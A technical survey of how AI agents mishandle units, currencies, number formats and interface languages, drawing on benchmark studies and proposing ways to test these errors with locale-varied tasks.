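In September 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft because one program wrote numbers in pound-seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software calculated the push from each small thruster firing and wrote it to a file for the navigation team. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the program didn't follow it. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor.

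Each error was small, but the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over nine months. The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars. It passed at about 57 km and could not have survived below 80 km.

The file also had visible format errors, which kept the navigators from using it for the first four months. The team fixed these, but the wrong unit remained because it produced valid numbers. Within a week of starting to use the file, the navigators saw signs that something was wrong, but they never found the cause. The spacecraft's own software calculated the same pushes in the correct unit and sent the results to Earth. According to NASA, comparing those results early with the tracking data might have revealed the mistake.

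An agent faces the same risk whenever a tool accepts a bare number. An argument called "temperature" will take 20 whether the tool expects Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tools whose names stayed the same while their arguments changed. It used 400 requests, 100 for each of four changes:

- splitting a date into year, month and day;
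- grouping separate arguments into one object;
- changing the unit or encoding, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit;
- renaming permitted values, such as "metric" to "SI".

The tool's description documented each change, so the agents didn't have to guess the convention, but unit conversion was still the hardest of the four. The paper's method for reducing errors helped agents choose the right tool and make a valid call, but not compute the converted value. Of the tests described here, this one is closest to a metamorphic test of units for agents, because the request stays the same while the tool's unit and the expected argument change together.

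Tools can also return a value in the wrong unit. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) inserts such mismatches into tool results, but it groups them with outdated values and false facts, so the group's score doesn't show how agents handle unit errors alone. One of its tools returns a metro trip of 9 km in 22 minutes, an average of 25 km/h. If the unit were changed to miles, the average would be 40 km/h, which is also normal for a metro, so an agent would have no reason to doubt the result.

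An agent may also carry forward a bad conversion from its own earlier steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted unit errors in half-finished solutions to word problems and had models continue them without tools. In the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 coped with the planted error and GPT-4o-mini did not.

Scientific work offers some indirect evidence of how common unit errors are. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) sorted the wrong answers of a GPT-5.2 baseline on college science problems. Of these, 35.7% were off by a factor of more than 100, which the paper attributes to units or exponents. A wrong formula can also produce an error that large. Confusing miles with kilometres, or pounds with kilograms, changes a result by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.2, so this method would not count those mistakes as unit errors.

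*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of an agent struggling with units. The researchers gave an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem from an international spacecraft navigation contest, which asks for a fleet's routes to mine asteroids. The agent wrote programs, ran them and tried to correct them from the error messages, but it never produced a valid solution. The researchers read more than 600 rounds of debugging and judged inconsistent units and reference frames to be the most serious and widespread source of error, though they did not publish a count. Although its instructions included a warning about consistent units, the agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and it often combined the units in the problem statement with a software library's different default units.

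Some of these mistakes caused visible errors, but the agent didn't always find the cause. In one example, it passed a distance in astronomical units (about 150 million kilometres each) to a routine that expected kilometres, and the routine found no route. The agent took this to mean that it should consider more launch dates, and kept widening the range without success. del Campo and colleagues note that the agent rarely printed intermediate values to look for the cause. Here, a printout would have shown distances close to 1 where the routine needed numbers in the hundreds of millions.

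## Currencies

Euros and dollars have no fixed conversion factor, unlike kilometres and miles. A tester who switches currencies therefore has to decide which amounts should stay in the original currency and which exchange rate to use for the rest.

### Notation, display and charge

"Changing the currency" can mean three things. The table shows each one for the invoice for 1,234.56 euros, using an invented exchange rate of 0.90 euros per dollar.

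| Change | User reads | Company owes | Payment order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | 1.234,56 € instead of €1,234.56 | EUR 1234.56 | EUR 1234.56 |
| Display | about $1,371.73 | EUR 1234.56 | EUR 1234.56 |
| Charge | $1,371.73 | USD 1371.73, if the supplier agrees to dollars | USD 1371.73 |

Changing the notation does not change any amount. Displaying dollars converts the figure in the agent's reply, but the company still owes euros, so the ledger entry and the payment order should stay the same. The payment should be converted only if the supplier agrees to charge in dollars. If the agent sends 1,371.73 dollars without that agreement and the supplier's bank converts them at 0.89 euros per dollar, the supplier receives 1,220.84 euros, and 13.72 euros of the invoice remain unpaid.

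PayPal's *Currencies* distinguishes the presentment currency, which the customer deals with, from the settlement currency, in which the seller receives the money. The first term covers both the price on the website and the charge, which a tester needs to keep apart. Stripe's *Supported currencies* adds the currency of the customer's card or bank account. If a company pays a euro invoice from a dollar account, its bank debits dollars at the bank's own rate. The checker should compare the payment order with the invoice and ignore the debit, unless the test also fixes the bank's rate and fee.

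Booking systems may show converted prices next to the actual ones. Travelport's flight-booking interface puts converted amounts in fields called ApproximateBasePrice and ApproximateTotalPrice, according to its *Air Pricing with Alternate Currencies*. An agent that copies one of these amounts into a payment has mistaken a display price for the actual charge. In Galileo, one of the reservation systems behind the interface, the base fare, the tax and the total can each be in a different currency. Suppose the fare is 200 dollars, the tax is 30 euros and a dollar buys 0.90 euros. The total is 233.33 dollars, but an agent that adds the numbers without converting gets 230, an error small enough to go unnoticed.

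### What a conversion depends on

An exchange rate depends on the day and the source. Canada's National Joint Council, in its guidance on official travel, lists Bank of Canada rates for February 2017. A US dollar cost 1.3055 Canadian dollars on 16 February and 1.3102 the next day. There is no rate for 20 February, a bank holiday. For countries the Bank of Canada does not cover, travellers may use another source, such as the website OANDA.

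A single invoice can require two exchange rates, one when it is recorded and another when it is paid. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a bookkeeping benchmark, gives the example of a US manufacturer that owes 37,480.16 pounds on a bill. The manufacturer records the bill in April at 1.3234 dollars per pound, or 49,601.24 dollars, and pays it in June at 1.3720, or 51,422.78 dollars. The correct ledger shows both amounts and a currency loss of 1,821.54 dollars, although the debt in pounds never changed. An agent that uses one rate throughout will get the books wrong.

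Stripe warns that the customer's bank may add a foreign exchange fee if the charge is not in the card's currency. The exchange rate also depends on which currency is being bought, because banks sell a currency for more than they pay for it. An agent can also apply a rate the wrong way round, dividing when it should multiply. At 0.90 euros per dollar, 200 dollars is 180 euros, but dividing gives 222.22 euros.

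A tool can hide the choice of exchange-rate date. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, one conversion tool takes an optional date and uses the current date by default. If an agent converts an April bill in June and omits the date, it gets June's rate without any error message.

A test has to fix the exchange rate inside the environment, in a file or in the response of a conversion tool, because otherwise the source run and the follow-up run may use different live rates and a correct agent can fail. It should also specify the date, the direction, any fee and the rounding rule. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks for agents that operate a computer, has a suitable design. Its reference solution for an expense spreadsheet takes the rates for six currencies from a fixed table, recalculates each amount in dollars and shows any discrepancy in a separate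 column.

Invented rates also expose an agent that relies on memory. In *SEAL* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated travel service, 15,400 pounds convert to exactly 22,000 dollars, or about 1.43 dollars per pound. An agent that remembered the rate of 1.3234 from the bookkeeping example would enter 20,380.36 dollars. The tester can also multiply the number of euros per dollar and every euro price by the same factor. The dollar prices then stay the same, so the agent should make the same choice, but an agent that uses a remembered rate may not.

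### A hotel limit

Suppose a company allows 200 dollars a night for hotels, and the environment sets the rate at 0.90 euros per dollar, without fees. The limit is 180 euros. A room at 180.40 euros costs 200.44 dollars, so the agent should reject it. Several mistakes would lead it to accept the room:

| What the agent does | Price it compares with $200 |
|---|---|
| Converts correctly | $200.44 |
| Rounds to whole dollars first | $200 |
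| Uses an old rate of 0.905 | $199.34 |
| Uses 1.1 dollars per euro, a rounded rate | $198.44 |
| Compares euros with dollars | 180.40 |
| Multiplies by 0.90 instead of dividing | $162.36 |

The room becomes acceptable at a rate of at least 0.902, which is 0.22% above the correct rate. The Canadian rate moved by 0.36% between 16 and 17 February 2017, so a day-old rate could change the decision.

With only this room, the tester can't tell which mistake the agent made. It helps to offer four rooms whose guest ratings rise with the price and ask for the best-rated one within the limit.

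| Room price in euros | Price in dollars | Likely cause if the agent books it |
|---|---|---|
| 178.00 | $197.78 | none, this is the correct room |
| 180.40 | $200.44 | rounding or an old rate |
| 195.00 | $216.67 | no conversion |
| 215.00 | $238.89 | conversion in the wrong direction |

The hotel lists and charges the dollar prices in the source run and the euro prices in the follow-up run. The chosen room is an invariant outcome, and the amount charged is a converting one.

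### Shared symbols and currency codes

Currencies often share a symbol. Stripe's table of minimum charges uses $ for seven currencies, including those of Australia, Canada, Hong Kong and Mexico, and a form of kr for the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish crowns. The sign ¥ can mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan, and a yuan is worth roughly twenty times as much as a yen.

Suppose a user in Chicago asks for a room in Toronto for at most $200, and a hotel lists one at $250. The user probably means US dollars, and the hotel's price is probably in Canadian dollars. At the exchange rate on 16 February 2017, the room costs 191.50 US dollars, which is within the limit. An agent that treats both amounts as the same currency will reject the room without showing an error. If neither the user's country nor the hotel's is available, the case is undetermined.

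Models tend to assume dollars. When Miao and colleagues gave no clue about the user's country, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stated every price in dollars. They suggest a possible reason is that "USD" appears about 113 million times in a large collection of web text, twice as often as all the other currencies in their test combined.

ISO 4217 codes distinguish currencies that share the $ sign, such as USD, CAD and MXN. But tools don't always follow the standard. The ISO code for the yuan is CNY, but the conversion tool in *D-CORE* (2026), a study of tool use, takes RMB. Stripe requires lower-case codes. *TOUMAII* (2026), a set of correct and incorrect tool calls, includes a request for the price of Bitcoin in which a model wrote "USD" where the tool specified "usd". A case-sensitive tool would return an error, which the agent could see and correct.

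### Smallest units

Many payment interfaces take amounts as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit. For an amount a in a currency with e decimal places, the agent has to send

n = a × 10ᵉ

When an amount is given in a currency's smallest unit, 5000 means 50 dollars, 5,000 yen or 5 Kuwaiti dinars, because the dollar has two decimal places, the yen none and the dinar three. An agent that always multiplies by 100 to convert to the smallest unit will charge 500,000 yen instead of 5,000.

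The opposite mistake is to send 50 for a charge of 50 dollars. Stripe would accept this as a charge of 50 cents, its minimum for sellers who receive dollars. If the agent sent 49 for a charge of 49 dollars, it would get an error. A tester looking for silent errors therefore needs amounts of at least 50 dollars.

Interfaces also differ in how many decimals they use for the same currency. Datatrans, a payment company, uses none for the Icelandic króna and the Ugandan shilling. Stripe still expects two for both, to stay compatible with older software, although the decimals must always be zero.

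| Intended charge | Number for Stripe | Number for Datatrans |
|---|---|---|
| 50 US dollars | 5000 | 5000 |
| 5,000 yen | 5000 | 5000 |
| 5,000 Icelandic krónur | 500000 | 5000 |
| 5,000 Ugandan shillings | 500000 | 5000 |

Stripe takes króna amounts in hundredths, even though the króna has no decimals, so an agent that sends 5000 to charge 5000 krónur will charge only 50. The agent has to read the interface's documentation instead of relying on general knowledge. Other interfaces take ordinary amounts. According to IXOPAY's *Currencies*, a charge of 100 yen can be written in its interface as 100.000, which a German reader would take for a hundred thousand.

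Ordinary software makes these mistakes too. According to the help pages of CoachRx, a program for fitness coaches, a shop page may show a hundred times the expected price if its price record dates from before the developers corrected the handling of currencies without decimals. A good test for an agent sends the same charge through two interfaces with different rules. The number in the tool call should change to follow each interface's rules, but the customer should pay the same amount.

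### Evidence from agents and models

No published benchmark appears to measure how often agents get a currency wrong when only the currency in a task changes. There are individual cases, and some broader tests in which currency is one of several difficulties.

*SEAL* has the clearest case. A user asks an agent to set a travel budget of 15,400 pounds, but the tool takes amounts in dollars. Before training, the model entered 15400, and the tool confirmed a limit of 15400.0 without naming a currency. This silent error cut the budget by 30%. After training, the model converted the amount and entered 22000. *SEAL* does not name the model in this example, but the paper's default is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, old model.

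*ReflectPO* (2026) describes a similar mistake. The agent noted in its reasoning that it needed to convert the currency, but still entered a budget of 20,000 yuan as 20,000 dollars. It then changed the limit to 2,857.14. A checker that looks only at the final state would pass this run. That is reasonable for a budget setting, but if the first call had been a payment, the money would already have left the account.

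Tumpati and colleagues tested six models without tools. They gave the models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and asked for ledger entries and a balance sheet. On bundles that involved foreign currency, the entries of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 led to the right balance sheet in 8% of cases, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok-4.3, DeepSeek Chat and Qwen 3 235B never did.

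These figures don't isolate the effect of currency, because foreign currency appeared only in the harder bundles, often together with leases or deferred tax. Some topics without currencies had similar results. GPT-5, for example, scored 0% on bundles with deferred tax. The researchers also planted contradictions in some documents, and the models caught those involving currency about as often as average. Combined, the six models identified 72% of conflicting exchange rates and 70% of payments that did not match the foreign invoice, compared with 72% of all planted contradictions.

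Current agents can handle payments well when there is only one currency. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79. Across all models, 175 of 960 runs failed, mostly because the agent paid twice or paid more than the listed price. No failure category concerns currency, since every purchase used USDC, a digital token that the researchers valued at one dollar. The benchmark's checker compares each payment with the seller's quote and the agent's expense report, so a tester could extend the benchmark by having some sellers quote in euros. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tested football-ticket agents in six languages. The agents had to respect prices and account balances, but none of their five tools converts currencies.

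Even without a conversion, changing the currency name may affect the arithmetic. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) changed the currency in school maths problems and kept the numbers. One problem asks for the cost of filling a pool of 120 cubic feet at $.1 per cubic foot. Almost all the models, which had no tools, correctly answered 12 dollars. When the price was in Haitian gourdes, models calculated as if it were 1 gourde, a tenfold error. The paper attributes this to a bias towards familiar currencies, but the notation may have contributed. The changed problem has "HTG .1", with a space before the decimal point, so a model could read the point as the end of an abbreviation. Writing 0.1 in both versions would separate the two explanations.

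The reference answer can also contain a currency error. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test on financial documents, a system treated a share price of 0.20 Hong Kong dollars as yuan and calculated a market-to-book ratio of 0.40. The paper gives 2.83 as the correct answer, after multiplying the price by an exchange rate of 7.0. But a Hong Kong dollar is worth a little less than one yuan, and 7.0 looks like the rate for the US dollar. Unless the question prescribed that rate, the true ratio is just under 0.40, so the system's answer was much closer than the paper's.

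## Interface language

Switching an accounting program from English to German translates its labels and may also move buttons and reorder lists. An agent may start passing German words to tools that accept only English ones. The correct ledger entry for an invoice stays the same, for example EUR 1234.56, due on 2027-04-03.

### Four language settings

Four parts of a task can each have their own language.

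| Part of the task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | the request to enter and pay the invoice |
| Screen or tool descriptions | the ledger's menus, or the text that explains a tool's arguments |
| Stored data | the invoice, the supplier list and earlier ledger notes |
| Required output | the reply to the user, or a note to a colleague |

An accountant in Munich might write the request in Polish, use a German ledger, attach an English invoice and ask for a note in French. In a locale relation (φ, σ, ψ), φ changes the instruction and σ changes the screen and the data. The output language usually comes from the request, so φ sets it and ψ must account for it. In this example, the note should be in French, with the same amount and date.

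With two languages, the four settings allow 16 combinations, and with five languages, 625. A tester who can't run them all can start from an all-English task and change one setting at a time, which takes four follow-up versions for each new language. A fifth version, entirely in the new language, is also worth running because many people work that way and because the other four versions each mix two languages, which can cause errors of its own.

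### What else changes with the screen

Arabic reads from right to left, so macOS mirrors its layout in Arabic. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025), a benchmark for agents on macOS, describes how the Apple menu moves to the top right corner and the Settings icon moves from the right side of the icon bar to the left. A click at the old position opens something else.

Changing the interface language can reorder alphabetical lists because the words change. Germany comes under G in an English list of countries, under D in a German one (Deutschland) and under A in a French one (Allemagne). Sorting rules also differ between languages. Swedish puts ä after z, while German sorts it with a. A request to open "the third supplier in the list" may therefore refer to a different supplier in each run, so the tester should name the supplier instead.

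Keyboard shortcuts often come from the local word for a command. In the Spanish version of Microsoft Word, Ctrl+G saves the document (*guardar*) and Ctrl+S underlines text (*subrayar*). An agent that presses Ctrl+S to save its work will leave the file unsaved.

Excel translates the names of its functions, and the mark between arguments depends on the computer's regional settings.

| Where the formula appears | Formula |
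|---|---|
| Typed into English Excel with US settings | `=IF(B2>1.5,1,0)` |
| Typed into German Excel with German settings | `=WENN(B2>1,5;1;0)` |
| Stored in the workbook file in both cases | `IF(B2>1.5,1,0)` |

An agent that uses Excel's German interface has to type formulas in their German form. If it edits the file with a Python library instead, it needs the English form, even in a German office. Typing IF into German Excel causes a visible error, because the program doesn't recognise the name. When a function has the same name in both languages, the error can be silent. `=MAX(1,5)` returns 5 with US settings but 1.5 with German ones, where the comma is a decimal mark.

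In all these cases the correct actions differ between the runs but lead to the same final state, so a checker that compared clicks or keystrokes would mark correct runs as wrong. In one macOSWorld task, the agent must change the chosen dishwasher in a budget spreadsheet from model C to model B. The checker reads two cells, whose addresses are the same in every language. In other tasks, the names of document templates and the titles of windows change with the language. For some of these, Yang and colleagues wrote a separate setup script for each language or added more checking scripts.

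### Agents on a translated desktop

macOSWorld has 202 tasks in 30 applications, and 171 of them are available in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The agents see screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. Yang and colleagues tested six agents, all since replaced, including early computer-use agents from OpenAI and Anthropic (the latter based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet). In the main experiment, the instruction and the screen changed language together. On average the agents completed 19.3% of tasks in English, 17.7% in Russian, 17.2% in Chinese, 15.8% in Japanese and 13.7% in Arabic.

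The mirrored layout explains some of the failures in Arabic. Anthropic's agent clicked on the right side of the icon bar, where Settings would be in the other languages. It managed to open Settings only through the Apple menu, which took two steps instead of one. Extra steps matter because each task was limited to 15 screenshots or 30 turns. But the agent's score fell from 44.4% in English to 31.6% in both Arabic and Chinese, and Chinese screens aren't mirrored, so mirroring can't be the only cause of the lower scores.

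A second experiment, with OpenAI's agent only, kept the instruction in English and changed the language of the screen.

| Screen language | Instruction in the same language | Instruction in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Russian | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Japanese | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Arabic | 28.1% | 22.8% |

With an English instruction, an Arabic screen lowered success by 10.5 points, and screens in the other languages lowered it by 1 to 4. Success rose again when the instruction was in the same language as the screen. One likely reason is that an agent with an English instruction has to translate a button's name before it can find the button. The experiment doesn't include the reverse case, such as an Arabic instruction with an English screen, so it can't separate the effect of matching languages from the effect of the instruction's language.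 The differences are also small, and the gap between 28.1% and 22.8% is only nine tasks.

### The same screens in six languages

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *MPR-GUI* that in macOSWorld the layout and the route through the menus change along with the words, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it. They remove the problem by replacing interaction with questions about matching screenshots. The screenshots come from phones and tablets and cover 39 everyday situations in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. Their benchmark, MPR-GUI-Bench, has 12,936 four-option questions, or 2,156 per language, such as which element is directly below the search bar. Because the models only answer questions, the benchmark tests whether they understand a screen, which an agent must do before it can act.

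The questions test eight skills, including identifying what a button does, where it is and what the user is trying to achieve. The overall score is a weighted average of the accuracy on each skill. Six of the seven models in the main comparison scored highest in English, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in Chinese.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
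| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.1 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| UI-TARS 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 71.0 | 67.9 |

Because the screens match, these gaps can't come from a mirrored layout or a longer route through the menus, but some are still hard to attribute to language. When asked what a screen element does, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.0% in English and 81.6% in Thai but only 53.4% in Japanese, where the much smaller Qwen model scored 79.2%. The scores for inferring the user's goal are also coarse. Nearly all are multiples of four, which suggests that each language had 25 questions and that one answer changes a score by four points.

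Chen and colleagues also reduced the gap without retraining. They ran matching English and non-English inputs through a model, recorded the difference between its internal representations in the layers most sensitive to language, and used that difference to shift the non-English representations towards the English ones. Scores in languages other than English rose by 6.5% on average. This suggests that the models can often interpret a screen in English but use that ability less in other languages. The method needs access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

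The two benchmarks measure different effects. Screens with matching layouts show the effect of the words alone, while a real desktop also includes the layout changes that users in Cairo would see. MPR-GUI-Bench has no right-to-left language, and it changes the language of the question and the screen together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Translating only the instruction

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) took 805 tasks from four existing benchmarks and translated the instructions into eleven languages, including German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It left the tools, documents and websites unchanged, mostly in English. Each benchmark had one agent, which ran it three times per language. The loss is the English score minus the average score over the eleven other languages. For attacks, the loss is instead the increase in the success rate, because a higher rate is worse.

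| Tasks | Loss with each agent's usual model | Loss with GPT-5-mini in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions that need web search (GAIA) | 12 points | 10 points |
| Resisting attacks that cause misuse of tools (ASB) | 14.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

The losses were larger when translators had changed more of the input. A software task consists largely of code, which stays the same, whereas a research question is almost all ordinary language. Four benchmarks are too few to establish this relationship, since they also differ in the skills they require. However, the agent that lost 12 points on the research questions lost almost nothing on the mathematics problems, which supports the relationship by ruling out the agent's design as the cause.

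Faulty translations account for part of the loss. Native speakers judged 94.2% of a sample of translations to be answerable. If the other 5.8% were spread evenly and the agent failed them all, its success rate on research questions would fall by about 3 points from the English rate of 47.4%. The actual drop was about 12 points, to 35.8%. When Hofman and colleagues translated the instructions back into English before the agent saw them, success rose to 42.0%, recovering about half of the loss. Letting the agent decide whether to translate helped slightly less.

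### Tool descriptions, data and replies

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translates successive parts of the same tasks into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agents, which run on GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, act as customer service staff in retail, air travel and telecoms. They talk to a simulated customer and change records through tools. The expected final state is equivalent in every language.

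| Parts in the other language | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Conversation | 0.61 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and data | 0.51 |

Changing the language of the conversation alone made almost no difference, but changing the language of everything lowered scores by 11 points. The result for tool descriptions is harder to interpret because it covers only two of the three agents. In English, the three agents averaged 0.75, 0.66 and 0.45. Depending on which agent is missing, the other two averaged between 0.56 and 0.71 in English, so the loss could be large or close to zero.

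The simulated customer, also a language model, made serious mistakes more often outside English too. The rate was 21% in English and between 23% and 31% in the fully translated setting. Some of the 11 points may therefore be due to the customer's mistakes rather than the agent's.

The language of the required output matters most when the output is prose. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese as the languages of the instruction, source text and answer. Each of 20 models completed 2,430 short tasks without tools. Answers had to be correct in meaning, language and form.

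Average success was 81.9% for answers in English, 71.1% in Spanish and 70.6% in Chinese, a range of 11.3 points. Success varied by 2.9 points with the language of the source text and by 1.8 points with the language of the instruction. Strict scoring explains some of the gap between Spanish and English, because a Spanish answer that kept an English phrase such as "Room 327" failed. In a sample of 600 Spanish answers, a more lenient rule turned 52 failures into successes.

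The effect was much smaller when the task was to extract a final value, such as a deadline after several changes. On this task, answers in Chinese (74.6%) did as well as answers in English (74.3%). This task is the closest to filling in a ledger field, so an agent that writes worse prose in German than in English may still do bookkeeping equally well in both.

### Values in the wrong language

Argument language mismatch occurs when an agent picks the right tool but passes it a value in the wrong language. The mismatch can go in either direction. Suppose a German user asks an agent to record a purchase of printer paper.

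| Argument | Correct value | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Expense category, from a fixed English list | office_supplies | Büromaterial |
| Payment reference, in the user's words | Rechnung 4711 | Invoice 4711 |
| Search term for a German catalogue | Druckerpapier | printer paper |

The first mistake will probably cause an error message, but the other two may not. The bank will accept an English reference, and an empty search result looks as if the shop has no printer paper.

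Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, studied tools that expect English values. They translated requests from a standard tool-calling test into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little training text, and left the tools in English. Each of the 13 models had to produce a tool call from a single request and wasn't shown the result, so it couldn't correct the call. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, list the error rates for five of the models.

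| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the additional errors in Chinese and Hindi were values with the right meaning in the wrong language. To confirm the cause, Luo and colleagues translated the requests again but left the words needed as values in English. These mismatches dropped sharply, and some models, including GPT-5, did at least as well as in English, so the models had understood the Chinese around the values. In Igbo, the models rarely copied the user's words into the values, and misunderstood requests made up a larger share of the errors.

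The scoring makes the rates look somewhat worse than they are. A value had to match the expected one exactly, but the translators preserved only the meaning of each request, so a model could not always recover the original English wording. If "queen-size bed" became "a large bed" in Chinese, an answer of "large bed" counted as wrong. Replacing words with synonyms also raised the error rate when the requests stayed in English.

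*SEATauBench* found far fewer errors of this kind. Even with everything translated, agents passed wrong arguments about 0.9 times per 100 turns. The two most common mistakes, leaving out a required action and breaking a company rule, each occurred more than six times per 100 turns. Wrong arguments were rare partly because software converts translated values from the tool descriptions into the English ones the tool expects before each call, so an agent that passes the Thai name of a category still succeeds. A tester who wants to measure mismatch has to leave out this conversion.

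### Remedies

Luo and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require training. They told the model to pass all values in English, translated the request into English beforehand, or translated the values after the model produced them. All three reduced mismatch in Chinese and Hindi, but none lowered the error rate to the English level. Models didn't always follow the instruction to use English, and translation sometimes replaced the expected word with a synonym, which failed the exact comparison. Translating the whole request generally worked better than translating the values alone, because the translator could use the context. In Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes increased errors.

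*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, Amazon, August 2026) addresses the opposite mistake, such as passing "gluten-free bread" when a Spanish user adds "pan sin gluten" to a food order. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models, mainly the 14-billion-parameter version, on Spanish requests. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct tool calls, and reinforcement learning, which has the model generate several calls and rewards the better ones. The reward depended partly on using the right language.

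| Method | All values in the right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to keep the user's language | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 67.4% |
| Both kinds of training | 79.3% | 61.3% |

For the trained models, these figures come from the version that did best on separate validation data. The order was different after a fixed amount of training, when the model trained with reinforcement learning got 51.5% of calls correct and the fine-tuned model got 40.4%. The paper also reports 66.9% for reinforcement learning in another comparison that appears to use the same method. Both kinds of training clearly helped, but the results don't show which is better. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on English maths problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, whereas reinforcement learning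 left it almost unchanged.

The two studies' prompts conflict. An agent told to pass everything in English would turn "pan sin gluten" into "gluten-free bread", and one told to keep the user's language would be more likely to put "Büromaterial" into a field that accepts only "office_supplies". Chauhan and colleagues allow exceptions where a tool requires English, but the agent has to recognise them from the tool's description. Without further training, the model used the right language for 92.3% of values from fixed lists but only 48.5% of free text.

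A tool's designer can avoid some of these errors. In an example from the same study, a currency converter receives the words "libras" and "dólares". If the tool required ISO codes, GBP and USD would be correct whatever language the user spoke. For other fixed lists, a conversion step like the one in *SEATauBench* can replace each translated value with its key. Neither approach works for a payment reference or a message, so the tool's description has to specify whose language to use.

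### Why translated tasks rarely test formats

An agent can do well on a German translation of a benchmark and still pay an invoice on 4 March instead of 3 April, because translators often keep the values, such as dates, that a locale test would change.

| Study | What the translators kept |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | proper nouns and file names |
| Hofman and colleagues | code, web addresses and equations |
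| Nguyen and colleagues | identifiers, status values and tool names |
| Zhan and colleagues | names, dates, times and room numbers that define the task |
| Chauhan and colleagues | identifiers and formats that a tool requires |

Keeping the date format fixed is good practice in a test of language. The expected answers stay valid, and if an agent fails only in German, the tester can rule out the date format as the cause. The ISO dates on LoWAgent's translated websites serve the same purpose.

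Where translators have no such rule, the formats may change unpredictably. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* found that small models often get dates and numbers wrong when they translate, so a task translated by a model may mix German and American formats even if every sentence reads well. Formats may also be hard to predict when a tester switches the language of a whole computer. On a Mac, language and region are separate settings, so the tester has to check which formats changed.

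To test language and format separately, the tester can prepare four versions of the invoice, combining English or German text with American or German formats. Every version keeps the invoice date of 20 March, which makes the date order clear because 20 can't be a month. An agent has a problem with the formats if it fails both versions with German formats, and with the language if it fails both versions with German text. If the agent fails only when the text and formats don't match, it is probably inferring the format from the language of the text.

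## How agents misread and mix conventions, and how often

Combining two languages with two sets of formats can show whether language or format causes a failure, but not at which step the agent went wrong. The agent may have misread the invoice, or read it correctly but recorded it incorrectly in the ledger. Two large benchmarks from September 2026 count such mistakes, and their figures differ several-fold.

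### Four errors

| Error | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | takes a value from its source under the wrong convention | reads 03.04.2027 as 4 March |
| Carry-over | keeps using a convention from an earlier step where another one applies | copies 1.234,56 from a German invoice into a ledger that expects US notation |
| Wrong output convention | knows the right value but writes it in a form that doesn't suit the reader or the file | tells a customer in Milan that she owes €1,250.50 |
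| Mixed file | leaves two conventions side by side in one file | adds 1.5 kg to a column in which all other weights have a decimal comma |

The categories overlap. An agent that copies 1.234,56 into a US ledger makes a carry-over error and also leaves a mixed file. But a tester can usually tell what happened from the final state and the record of tool calls. After a misreading, the agent's outputs agree with one another, so the ledger, the payment order and the email all give 4 March. If the ledger and the payment order have 3 April, and only the note to a colleague in London has 04/03/2027, the agent understood the date but wrote the day and month in the wrong order.

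Carry-over depends on the agent's earlier tasks, so a tester can check for it by running a German invoice on its own and then again after ten American ones. An agent that fails only after the American invoices has probably kept their convention. The argument language mismatch that Liu and colleagues report is a similar error, but the agent carries over a language instead of a format.

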